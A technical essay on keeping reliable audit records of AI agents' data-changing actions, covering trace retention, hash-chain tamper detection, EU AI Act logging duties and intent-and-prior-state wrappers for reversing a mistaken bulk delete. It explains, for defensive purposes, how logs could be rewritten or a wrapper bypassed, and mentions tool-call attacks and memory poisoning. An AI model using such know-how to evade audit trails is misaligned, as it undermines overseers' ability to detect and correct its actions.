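Some services keep traces longer when users show interest in them. Splunk keeps traces that a user has viewed for up to 13 months, and Datadog keeps viewed traces for as long as the account exists. LangChain's *Why are my traces being automatically upgraded to extended retention?* lists three triggers for extended retention: feedback on the trace, a match with an automation rule, and addition to a human review queue. This is sensible for debugging, but nobody is likely to open the trace of a bulk delete that caused no error until a customer complains, and by then the trace may have expired.

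A company that uses LangSmith could write an automation rule that matches every run in which the agent called a data-changing tool. LangSmith would then keep those traces for 400 days, for which LangChain charges extra. Enterprise customers can also make extended retention the default for a whole workspace, according to LangChain. If a company hosts LangSmith itself, its administrator decides which retention periods users can choose.

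### Deletion, editing and export

LangSmith users can permanently delete a single trace or a whole project. In Langfuse, a dataset (a saved collection of examples) can refer to a trace, but Langfuse still deletes the trace when the retention period ends, and the reference then points to nothing. LangSmith's datasets hold copies of a trace's inputs and outputs and never expire, so an operator could use one to preserve the arguments of the bulk delete.

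Deleted data can also survive by accident. A company that hosts Langfuse itself may keep its files in versioned storage, which retains old versions after a deletion. Langfuse doesn't remove those versions, so an administrator has to delete them or set a rule to delete them automatically. The leftover copies might make a repair possible, but they are a problem if the company has promised to erase a customer's data.

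Editing a trace is harder to detect than deleting one. If a company runs its own trace store, an administrator who can write to the underlying database could shorten the list of deleted customers, and the trace would still look normal. Some platforms keep a separate log of what users do in them. Datadog says its log, Audit Trail, goes back 90 days if the customer has enabled it and seven days otherwise. The record of who removed a trace may therefore expire before anyone looks for it.

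A company can export its traces before they expire, but the export may not include everything, such as inputs and outputs that LangSmith keeps in separate files. The safest test is to export a run that includes a large deletion, disconnect from the platform, and check that the archive still contains the full arguments, error messages and identifiers that connect the spans.

Keeping its own archive also makes the company less dependent on one vendor. Agent Security Index's *Agent audit & observability* lists 13 tools for tracing and auditing agents. Seven of them, including Langfuse and Arize Phoenix, belong to companies that have been acquired since May 2025 or have agreed to be. Helicone was acquired in March 2026 and is now in maintenance mode.

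### A bulk delete discovered after 50 days

Suppose the company discovers the support agent's bulk delete on 1 October, 50 days after the run. LangSmith's extended retention is the only setting in the table that would have kept the trace, unless someone had viewed it in Datadog or Splunk.

The company has a database backup from the night before the run. It compares the backup with the live database and finds 1,420 records missing. The agent deleted 1,200 of these, and staff deleted the other 220 for good reasons, some because customers had asked the company to erase their data. Without the trace, the company can't tell which are which. It can leave all 1,420 records deleted, including the 1,200 the agent removed, or restore them all, including the 220 that should stay deleted, which may break privacy law.

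The ten updates are no easier to identify, because hundreds of accounts may have changed from "active" to "closed" since August and the backup doesn't show which closures the agent made. The company could answer both questions from the database's own log of changes, if it still has that log.

Backups can also expire before the traces do. If the company keeps its traces for 400 days but its backups for 30, then after day 30 it has a list of 1,200 identifiers and no backup to restore from. The repair needs both, so it is possible only within the shorter of the two periods. A drawback of keeping traces longer is that full tool arguments contain customers' personal data.

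### A hash chain with three records

Append-only storage lets users add records but not change or delete existing ones. Some databases and file stores can enforce this for a set period, but whoever controls the settings may be able to turn the protection off. A hash chain helps an auditor detect changes but doesn't prevent them.

In a hash chain, a program calculates each record's hash from the record's content together with the hash of the record before it. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones:

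| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `update_customer`, one identifier, status "closed" | GENESIS | 3fa9 |
| 2 | `delete_customers`, 1,200 identifiers | 3fa9 | b71c |
| 3 | `refund_payment`, timeout | b71c | 08e4 |

Suppose an administrator edits record 2 to list only 12 identifiers. An auditor's program recalculates the hash of record 2 and gets d250, which doesn't match the stored b71c. If the administrator replaces the stored hash with d250, the mismatch moves to record 3, which still stores b71c as the previous hash. Removing record 2 also breaks the chain, since record 3 would then follow a record whose hash is 3fa9.

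But anyone can calculate a hash, so an administrator who can write to the whole log could change record 2, recalculate its hash as d250, and then recalculate record 3's hash as 9c16. The new chain would be consistent, and the auditor's program would accept it.

The company can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to someone the administrator has no power over, such as an outside auditor or a public timestamping service. If the auditor received 08e4 on the evening of the run and the third record now has the hash 9c16, the auditor can tell that the chain was changed. The outside copy also helps detect records deleted from the end of the chain. If the administrator deleted record 3, records 1 and 2 would still form a valid chain, but its last hash would not match the auditor's copy.

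If the log's hash matches the auditor's copy, the records up to that point have the same content and order as when the company sent the hash, as long as nobody can produce a different text with the same hash. Later records are unprotected until the company sends the next hash, so if it sends one every hour, an administrator has up to an hour to rewrite the newest records unnoticed.

Neither the chain nor the outside copy can reveal that an action was never recorded. If the agent's program failed to log the bulk delete, the refund would become record 2, with 3fa9 as its previous hash. The chain would still verify, and the auditor's copy would match it. The chain also can't detect spans lost before they reach the trace store or records that were false when written.

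When the company deletes record 1 at the end of its retention period, it has to keep that record's hash so that an auditor can start checking from record 2. The company may also prefer to store the tool's arguments elsewhere and put only their hash in the chain. It can then erase personal data in the arguments without breaking the chain, but doing so also removes information it would need for a repair.

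Hash chains seem to be rare in agent tracing. Of the 13 tools in Agent Security Index's list, only Agentmetry, which records the activity of coding agents, mentions one in its description. Hash chains are also awkward to add to an ordinary trace store, since spans arrive late and from several machines. The chain would preserve the order in which spans arrived, which may differ from the order of the actions.

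### Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail

Ojewale and colleagues designed an audit trail that uses a hash chain to record how an organisation builds, approves and runs a language model. Their architecture has three layers, called capture, store and use.

The capture layer collects events from existing software and from people. Technical events cover three stages:

- Development, with events such as the start of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), an evaluation or a saved version of the model.
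- Deployment, with events such as a completed release, a wider rollout or a change to the settings of the live system, including its prompts.
- Operation, with events for requests and responses, triggered guardrails, detected drift in the model's behaviour, and the opening and closing of incidents.

People add three other types of event. An approval authorises something, such as a dataset or a release. A risk waiver permits an exception to the usual controls. An attestation is a formal statement, for example that the organisation has a licence for its training data. Each is recorded with the person responsible, the reason and the scope of the decision.

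All events share certain fields, including the time, the actor, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and the two hashes. A free-form field holds any other details. The store layer keeps the events in append-only form and can add each writer's digital signature. In the use layer, auditors check the chain, filter events to reconstruct a timeline, and export evidence.

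The accompanying Python library, `llm-audit-trail`, implements part of this. It connects to common software for training and serving models, and a command-line program prompts people for approvals, waivers and attestations. The library writes each event as one line of a text file. It calculates the hashes with the widely used SHA-256 standard, and a verification function reports the position of the first mismatch. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log, but an auditor also needs an outside copy of the latest hash to detect records cut from the end. Their architecture includes outside timestamping as an option. They acknowledge that the check shows completeness only relative to the stored log.

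This audit trail would help the company work out which runs to check. The support agent was working from a mistaken instruction. An event for the prompt change would show when that instruction went live, and the matching approval would show who authorised it. If it was live from 3 to 20 August, the company would know to check every run between those dates. The trail wouldn't help much with repairing each run, because it has no event type for a tool call and no field for prior state, and the library stores only hashes and at most a short preview of requests and responses. A developer could put old values in the free-form field, but the design doesn't require this.

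### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in certain products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The duties fall on providers and deployers, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* defines. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes.

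The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after its release, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

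Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*; European Commission, *Article 26*). They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly on personal data, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it, and report serious incidents.

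None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online database of law, gives these dates:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in service by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
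| Such existing systems, if intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The Council of the EU (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities that will enforce the rules. It also clarifies that, under the exemption for existing systems, a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. An agent that changes every month may soon lose the exemption, though a new prompt wouldn't necessarily count as a significant design change.

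### Would an agent trace meet these duties?

An ordinary customer support agent is probably not high-risk, so the company in the example may have no duty to log anything under these articles. A bank whose agent assesses people's loan applications probably would have to keep logs. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the Commission's draft guidelines treat connected systems as a whole, so the bank couldn't avoid the rules by splitting the work among several agents.

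Instrumentation records events automatically, so the bank's traces could meet part of Article 12 quite easily. Of the standard retention settings in the table above, only LangSmith's extended retention meets the six-month requirement, which is about 183 days. The articles don't mention sampling, so it is less clearly a problem, but a bank that discarded 90% of its agent's runs would struggle to argue that it could identify risky situations from the rest.

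It is also debatable whether the contents are sufficient. Article 12 lists required fields only for biometric identification, so a bank might claim that a default span with a tool's name and times is enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that even logs with inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient where people and AI work together. It reasons that such logs don't capture unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, which often cause serious failures. This reading doesn't bind any regulator. The guidelines that the Commission must issue on applying Articles 12 and 26 may settle the question.

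Compliance would ensure that some record of the run still exists when a customer complains in the fifth month. But it wouldn't make the agent's changes reversible, because Articles 12, 19 and 26 don't mention the prior state of data. They also don't require hash chains or any other protection against alteration.

### Standards for AI system logs

Technical standards are meant to fill in the detail that Article 12 leaves out. The main one is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging. Voting on the draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC, 2025), ran from November 2025 to February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the standard had reached the final draft stage by June. It still appears to be unfinished. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* lists it as a final draft, and iTeh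 Standards' *Artificial intelligence* gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version, which would leave providers less than six months before the first deadline.

A companion European standard, prEN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage in June. Smith explains that it builds on the international text and connects that text to the AI Act. Once the process is complete, a provider that follows the European standard can be presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements of the Act.

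*EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German engineering association VDE, summarises the 2025 draft. Under the draft, a system would log events from routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. The draft doesn't impose a fixed format, and it lets each organisation decide who may read, write or delete logs. It also calls for secure backups of logs that the law requires. The table of contents in DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), the German edition of the draft, lists a section on detecting anomalies in the logging component itself, which could help operators notice when records stop arriving.

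Much of the required information in VDE's summary concerns errors, including the failed operation, any retries and the steps taken to recover. Such a log would be useful for the support agent's refund, where the tool returned a timeout, but less so for the bulk delete, which raised no error. The draft's table of contents includes user requests and their results among the triggers for logging, but has no separate heading for changes a system makes to outside data.

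## Designs that add a change record to tracing

To reverse an agent's changes, a company needs the old data and evidence of what happened in the target system, and an ordinary trace seldom has either. The company can collect both, without changing its tracing, by putting a small program called a wrapper around every tool that changes data. Before each write, the wrapper saves the old data and records what the agent is about to do. Afterwards, it checks the target system and records the outcome.

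Databases have long used write-ahead logging, in which a database logs a description of each transaction before changing any data. After a crash, it reads the log and completes or cancels any unfinished transactions. Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026) point out in *LogAct* that this doesn't transfer directly to agents, because an agent may run arbitrary code that has no predefined undo. Their system, built at Meta, makes an agent log each intended action before carrying it out and log the result afterwards. An action interrupted by a crash therefore leaves a record, but none of the system's log entry types is for recording the state before the action.

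### The record of intent

The wrapper writes an intent record before the tool runs. For the invented support agent, it would contain:

- a new identifier for the change, and the change's number within the run
- the tool, the full arguments and the exact targets, including the system and account
- a reference to the saved copy of the old data, with its version numbers
- the agent, the user it is working for and anyone who approved the call
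- the identifiers of the trace, the span and the tool call
- the version of the instructions the agent was following

If the model issues a command to delete "all customers inactive since March", the wrapper first searches for the matching customers. It then records their 1,200 identifiers and deletes exactly those records. Otherwise the database might select a slightly different set when it runs the command.

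The wrapper has to confirm that the record is safe before it continues, but designs differ in which failures a "safe" record can survive. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) requires an agent's program to log a call with side effects before its tool starts, but counts a record as written once the operating system has it, even if it isn't yet on the disk. The record survives if the agent's process dies, but may not survive a power failure. Balakrishnan and colleagues built one version of their log on SQLite, which survives a restart but not the permanent loss of the machine, and another on a remote store, which survives both. An agent in a temporary cloud container needs a remote store, because the disk may disappear with the container.

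Even when the intent record is safely stored, a crash can occur after a change is made but before its result is recorded. *L3M* (2026) logs every effect before it happens, but somebody still has to check some calls or repeat them safely. The company can avoid this problem in a database it controls by writing the change and its record in the same transaction, so that the database saves both or neither. *Agent libOS* (2026) lists this kind of coupling among the mechanisms earlier systems used to provide guarantees about outside effects. The company can't use it for the refund because it can't add its own records to the payment provider's transactions.

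### Saving the old data

*CoAgent* (2026) divides each tool into three parts. `prepare` saves everything an undo would need, `exec` makes the change, and `reverse` is a script that restores the old state. Before a command that deletes a whole database, `prepare` copies its structure and rows, because nothing could reconstruct them later. CoAgent uses these copies to resolve conflicts between agents working at the same time, so it discards them when the agent's session commits its work. The support agent's company discovered the bulk delete after 50 days, so it would have to keep the copies much longer.

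Saving the old data just before the write also keeps the wrapper from recording an out-of-date value. If a colleague suspended an account after the agent read it as "active", the wrapper would save "suspended". To rule out a change in the few milliseconds between the save and the write, the wrapper can tell the database to apply the update only if the record's version hasn't changed since the save.

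The copy also has to show whether a value was empty or didn't exist. *EvoUndo* (2026), which makes changes to an agent's own configuration reversible, saves each old value with a flag for whether the entry existed. It also collects receipts for resources the change creates, because an undo has to remove those resources.

Developers can still overlook part of the state. Waghmare and Sufi tested the documented way to undo a commit in Git, the version control system, during an unfinished merge. It restored the branch and files but not the markers showing that a merge was in progress. Developers should therefore test each restore procedure, including in unusual situations, before relying on it.

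Shell commands are harder to cover because the wrapper may be unable to determine what they will change. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent that keeps each file's previous content so that a user can undo an edit with one command. Its undo list holds only 50 operations and doesn't cover changes that shell commands make to files. The agent also takes snapshots of the whole project folder at steps that modify files. These could record some changes that the list misses, but not changes to a remote database.

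### The procedure in pseudocode

```
run_write(call, run):
    targets = find_exact_targets(call)
    old     = read_with_versions(targets)
    copy    = save_and_confirm(old)
    change  = new_identifier()

    log_and_confirm(INTENT, change, run, call,
                    targets, copy, old.versions)
    # If anything above fails, refuse the call.
    # Nothing has changed yet.

    reply = call_tool(call, key=change, only_if=old.versions)
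    # Keep an error or a timeout as the reply.

    found = check_target(targets, change)
    # applied, partly applied, not applied or unknown

    if not log_and_confirm(OUTCOME, change, reply, found):
        block_further_writes(run)

    return reply, found
```

The change identifier also serves as the idempotency key if the target accepts one. `check_target` reads the affected records or looks up that key with the payment provider. If it finds nothing, a delayed request may still take effect, so the wrapper should record "unknown" after a timeout and check again later.

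The final `if` is easy to get wrong. The change may already have happened by then, so if the wrapper reported a logging failure as a failed tool call, the agent might repeat it. It is safer to return the real result and block the run's next write until somebody has fixed the log.

### An unsampled route and shared identifiers

Change records need a separate route from spans, because the pipeline that carries spans may sample, filter or shorten its data. In a simple arrangement, the wrapper writes each record to an append-only database on another machine and waits for confirmation. The copies of old data go to a file store. If a confirmation is lost and the wrapper resends the record, the database can detect the duplicate by its change identifier and type.

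The agent must not be able to bypass the wrapper or edit its records. Balakrishnan and colleagues run the component that executes model-written code separately from the components that approve actions, and let each component add only certain types of log entry. In the example, only the wrapper should have the password for changing the customer database.

To connect the records to everything else, the wrapper stores several identifiers:

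| Identifier | What it connects |
|---|---|
| Change identifier | The intent, the outcome, the saved copy and the request to the target |
| Trace and span identifiers | The change and the agent's trace |
| Tool call identifier | The change and the model's request in the message history |
| Database transaction or refund reference | The change and the target system's own log |
| Instruction version | All changes made under the same instructions |

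The company can use the instruction version to decide which runs to repair. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that anyone who finds a bad record can list the effects that followed from it. Here, one search for the mistaken instruction would return every intended write made under it, even if sampling had removed the traces.

The target's own log can be used to check whether the intent records are complete. If the wrapper has its own database account, a program can compare every change made by that account with the intent records each day. A change without an intent record means that a program used the account without going through the wrapper, or that the intent record was lost. For this check to work, the database must record the change identifier, for instance in an extra column.

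### When the records don't match

| Situation | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| An intent has no outcome | The program stopped before, during or after the write | Look up the change in the target, allow time for a delayed request, then add the outcome. Don't repeat the write before then. |
| An outcome has no intent | The log lost a record, or the wrapper has a fault | Pause the agent's writes. Find the change in the target's log and the old data in a backup. |
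| The target's log has a change with neither record | A program bypassed the wrapper | Do the same, and close the other route. |
| The target has changed since the agent's write | A person or another program edited it | Keep the newer data. Restore only what the later edit didn't affect, and let a person decide the rest. |

A recorded intent with no recorded outcome may be harmless, because the call may never have started. The design described in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* still marks such a call "outcome unknown" after a crash. The program then either gives the model that result, with advice to check before repeating the call, or stops the conversation until a person resolves the unknown outcome.

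In Balakrishnan and colleagues' design, a model reads the log after a restart, proposes commands to inspect the target, and then completes or reverses the interrupted work. The design can't guarantee that this will leave the system in a clean state. Looking up the change identifier is more predictable wherever the target supports it.

### Reversing the support agent's changes

The wrapper saves the old status of all ten updated customers, including the four whose status the agent never read. Suppose that one customer's record was at version 17 and "active" before the update, and at version 18 and "closed" after it. The company can reverse the update with a conditional command:

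```
UPDATE customers
SET status = 'active', version = 19
WHERE customer_id = '7d0c2f4e-58b1-4a6f-9e37-c1b2a4d80e65'
  AND version = 18;
```

A conditional update changes nothing if anyone has edited the record since the change it is meant to reverse, because the command then matches no rows. Waghmare and Sufi tested such updates in SQLite. The updates restored the old value when the later edit was to a different row, and left the row alone when the later edit was to the same row. The tests used only two test files for each case, and no other program was writing during the repair.

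With this condition, even correcting a phone number prevents the reversal. The company could instead check only that the status is still "closed", but then it might reopen an account that a colleague had reopened and later closed for a good reason. The database's change log would show whether this had happened.

For the bulk delete, the wrapper first copies all 1,200 customer records, along with any orders that the database will delete with them. It should also record the outcome for each customer, in case the deletion stops halfway. Similarly, a Particular Software product for managing messages between programs has an audit trail with entries for operations, plus a separate stream with an entry for each message in a bulk operation. Operators can filter out the detailed stream because it may be large, but a repair would need it.

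To restore the customers, a program inserts each saved record if no record with the same identifier exists. The program must skip customers who have since asked the company to erase their data, and the company must also erase the saved copies of their records. *PALA-1 Audit Records* (Sparysh and Verteletskyi, 2026), a draft internet standard, includes one way to erase the copies, called crypto-shredding. The company encrypts the data and later destroys the key, which makes the data unreadable without altering the log.

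The delete tool could also mark records as deleted and remove them after, say, 60 days. Until then, the old data would stay where it was, and reversing the deletion would mean removing 1,200 marks.

If nobody has changed the affected data since, the company can restore all 1,210 records, compared with at most six from the trace alone. Repairs should also go through the wrapper, so that the company can reverse any mistaken ones.

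### Compensating for the refund

The refund call timed out, so its first outcome record has the result "unknown". The wrapper later queries the provider using the idempotency key, finds that the customer received, say, $80, and adds the refund's reference number. The record now shows what happened, but the company can't reverse the refund by writing back an old value.

If the refund is still pending, the provider may be able to cancel it. Otherwise the company can ask the customer to accept a new charge of $80. The new charge is a compensating action, with its own intent, outcome and idempotency key, and a link to the original refund. It also needs its own approval, because permission to issue a refund doesn't cover charging the customer. *Agent libOS* likewise treats compensation as a separately authorised operation and doesn't attempt it automatically.

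A model shouldn't choose the compensating action on its own. Perera and colleagues criticise an earlier system, SagaLLM, because it asks a model to find both the compensating tool and its inputs, and the model might invent either. Developers can instead choose the compensating tool in advance and have a program copy the amount and reference number from the outcome record.

Some effects have only a partial remedy, or none. The company can reopen a closed account, but the customer has still lost several weeks of access. If closing the account sent an email, the customer has already read it. If the agent disclosed private information, the recipient will still know it after a file is restored. The company can still use the change record to find out whom to contact and what to correct.

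Because some actions cannot be reversed, it is better to identify them before the agent runs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions into compensable, partly compensable and non-compensable, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. CoAgent labels external emails and payments as unrecoverable and delays them until all agents earlier in its ordering have committed their work. Neither measure would detect a mistaken instruction that everyone had approved.

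The people doing the repair also need permission to write to the target, possibly long after the agent's access has ended. *Always-On Agents* found no work that tested rollback of a tool's effects after the relevant authority had lapsed. A company could keep a separate repair account and test it regularly.

### Storage and delay

The following estimate assumes that an intent and an outcome together take 3 KB, excluding long lists of identifiers, and that each customer record takes 2 KB.

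| Data from one support agent run | Size |
|---|---|
| Intents and outcomes for 12 writes | 36 KB |
| Old data for ten updates | 20 KB |
| The bulk delete's identifiers, in both its intent and its outcome | 94 KB |
| Copies of 1,200 deleted customers | 2,400 KB |
| Total | 2,550 KB |

At 100,000 such runs a month, the company would add 255 GB. If only one run in 100 included a bulk delete, the total would be about 7.8 GB a month, or roughly 100 GB after 400 days. Storing that 100 GB would cost about $10 a month at an assumed price of $0.10 per gigabyte per month. Deleted orders or large documents could add far more data.

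If each small read or confirmed write takes 10 milliseconds, an update adds 50 milliseconds of delay because it needs five of them: reading the old data, saving it, logging the intent, checking the target and logging the outcome. Ten updates therefore add half a second. If the bulk delete adds 1.5 seconds and the refund 0.3, the total delay is 2.3 seconds, or about 0.1% of a 40-minute run.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also found that logging took little time compared with calls to the model. Their log for a simple 30-second task was about 80 KB, of which 70 KB was the agent's initial instructions. Approval can take much longer. In a different experiment, requiring checks by both a rule-based program and a model before each action added 82% to the time.

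The main burden is likely to be developers' time. Each tool needs code to find its exact targets, save the right data, check the outcome and reverse the change, and developers must retest that code whenever the tool changes.

### Nian and colleagues' five dimensions

The wrapper should also make the agent's behaviour easier to audit. In *Auditable Agents*, published in April 2026, Nian and colleagues define five dimensions of an auditable system:

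| Dimension | Auditor's question | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The share of relevant actions in the record, and the share of necessary fields recorded for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The share of phases recorded, such as retries and approvals, and the amount of activity missing |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether the agent complied? | The share of rules that an auditor can decide from the record, and the time taken to detect a violation |
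| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility, and the average length recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | A four-level scale from no protection to digital signatures, and the time needed to verify the record |

"Recoverability" here means that an auditor can reconstruct an action, not that anyone can reverse it. Suppose an auditor needs to know the tool, target, arguments and outcome for each of the support agent's 12 writes. Default spans would cover all 12 but contain only the tool, which gives 100% coverage and 25% fidelity. The wrapper's records could raise fidelity to 100%. Prior state would affect the score only if the company added it to the required fields.

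One of the paper's three kinds of evidence is a scan of the code of six open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Nearly two-thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a model. These are security problems, so they are only indirect evidence about auditing. The raw count may also be too high, because a later version of the scanning program automatically classified 615 of its 680 findings in OpenClaw as likely false positives.

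The most relevant evidence for the wrapper comes from Aegis, a program that intercepts tool calls. It checks each call's arguments, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also keeps signed, hash-chained records of the full arguments, the output and the decision. In tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds (95th percentile 14.7, 99th percentile 23.1). At the median, the support agent's 12 writes would take about 0.1 seconds longer in total, so recording intent before acting looks practical. The measured delay doesn't include copying old data or checking the target afterwards.

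The remaining experiments looked at what an auditor can recover when logs are missing. The method hides statistical signals in the text that agents write, so that an auditor can later identify which agent wrote each part. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In tests that removed all agent identifiers, its agent-level attribution was only 21.5% to 24.5%, while other methods reached at most 4.2%. The method might help show which agent wrote a faulty request, but it can't recover 1,200 deleted records. Nian and colleagues note that no later analysis can supply a field that left no trace.

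All three sets of results come from tools the researchers developed themselves. The researchers have not yet fully audited any deployed system.

### LEDGER's review graphs

Even a complete record can be hard to read when a run has hundreds of steps. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, published in August, organise a recorded session into a graph, so that a reviewer can start from an agent's claim and work back to the evidence for it. They tested it with Codex:

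1. Small scripts save events at set points, such as before and after a tool call. LEDGER also copies the session's full transcript, because the scripts may miss some tools.
2. An ordinary program turns the transcript into Trace Records with links to the original text. It marks entries it doesn't recognise instead of dropping them.
3. A model groups these records into Evidence Nodes, such as a command with its output, or a file.
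4. The model groups the Evidence Nodes into phases of work, called Workflow Nodes.
5. It connects the nodes with six types of link, including "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports".

In one example, an agent analysed air-quality data. Its script failed because an optional software package was missing, and the agent repaired the script. A reviewer could follow links from the final claim back through the plot and tables to the successful run, the repair and the original failure.

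In the other example, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library. After the function passed its first tests, the agent added a check for missing nodes and tested it separately. Both behaviours are in one function in the finished code, but the graph shows which test covered each.

These examples suggest that the graph is useful for review, but Kim and colleagues didn't measure whether it helped reviewers find more errors or work faster. They also warn that the model may group records wrongly or choose the wrong links, so they treat the graph as an aid and keep the original records visible beside it.

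In a repair, a similar graph might help the reviewer find every action that followed from a mistaken instruction. The reviewer would have to follow more than the "supports" links because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. Li and colleagues built a graph that lets an auditor trace a harmful input forward to its later effects, and tested it on four attack scenarios.

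But a graph can't restore facts that nobody captured. Suppose the support agent closed two accounts, one active and one suspended, without reading them first. The records of the two calls could be identical apart from the customers' identifiers, and so could their parts of the graph. A model might predict that both accounts had been active, but no evidence would support that. If the wrapper had saved the old account records, the graph could link to them.

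### Extending OpenTelemetry or keeping a separate log

A company can send change records through OpenTelemetry or keep them in a separate audit log. OpenTelemetry has become more suitable for change records. Its *Deprecating Span Events API* explains that events are becoming named log records, connected to a trace by context instead of stored inside a span. An application can send a log record before a tool call ends, and sampling the trace doesn't normally remove the record.

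Reliable delivery is harder. mlenkeit (2024) proposed an OpenTelemetry project for audit logging, and a reviewer asked for prototypes of both the programming interface and a Collector with stronger guarantees that data arrives complete. One prototype written since then, *POC for go auditlog sdk* (MJarmo, 2025), stores audit records from Go programs in append-only files. Another, by Falkenberg, a developer at SAP, is for Java and has a separate audit interface and exporter. Neither seems to be part of a standard OpenTelemetry release yet.

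The transfer format also limits what the wrapper can learn from a reply. Under OpenTelemetry's *OTLP Specification 1.11.0*, a server that accepts only part of a request returns the number of records it rejected. If the wrapper sends 12 records together and the server rejects one, that number doesn't show which one. Sending each intent separately avoids this problem, but the wrapper still needs confirmation that the Collector saved the record to disk.

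| | OpenTelemetry log records | Separate audit log |
|---|---|---|
| New software | Little, if the company already uses a Collector | A database, access rules, backups and a search tool |
| Confirmation before the write | Needs extra development | Available from an ordinary database |
| Searching with traces | Easy | Requires matching identifiers |
| Risk of filtering to save money | Higher, because operators share the pipeline | Lower |

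Particular Software assigns allowed actions the "Information" log level and denied ones "Warning". An operator who kept only warnings would lose the entries for permitted actions, including those that changed something, and keep those for blocked attempts.

Standards for what these records contain may come later. IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request for a meeting at the internet standards body, proposes work on a shared data model for them. Sparysh and Verteletskyi's draft represents a span as two records, which would suit recording intent and outcome separately. Kube Agentic Networking's proposal *Observability in Agentic Networking* covers traces from proxies, which are programs that forward agents' requests. A proxy could log calls to tools that have no instrumentation, but it would need access to the target to save the old data.

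Some existing products could provide part of a separate log. Agent Security Index says Agentmetry records tool events from coding agents and certain MCP servers, and can optionally block calls before they run. The index's description doesn't mention saving old data.

For the support agent, a separate database looks like the better main record because it can confirm each intent before the agent acts. The wrapper can send a copy through OpenTelemetry so developers can see changes beside the trace. If that copy is lost, the company can still make the repair.

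### Whether to stop when logging fails

If the log is unavailable 0.1% of the time, it is down for about 43 minutes a month. With 100,000 runs of 12 writes each, about 1,200 writes would fall in that period. The company can delay them, refuse them, or let them through without a record.

The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* keeps working if its log fails. This is reasonable for files that are also in version control. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, by contrast, every edit was withheld when the old content couldn't be saved.

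When the log is unavailable, a company can apply different rules to different tools that change data. Updates, deletions and refunds could wait until the log is back. Adding a note to a customer's record is easy to correct by hand, so the wrapper might allow it and keep the change record in a local file until then. Urgent changes also need an exception. If somebody has stolen a customer's account, waiting 43 minutes to lock it could do more harm than a missing record, so a named employee should be able to authorise the change and write the record by hand.
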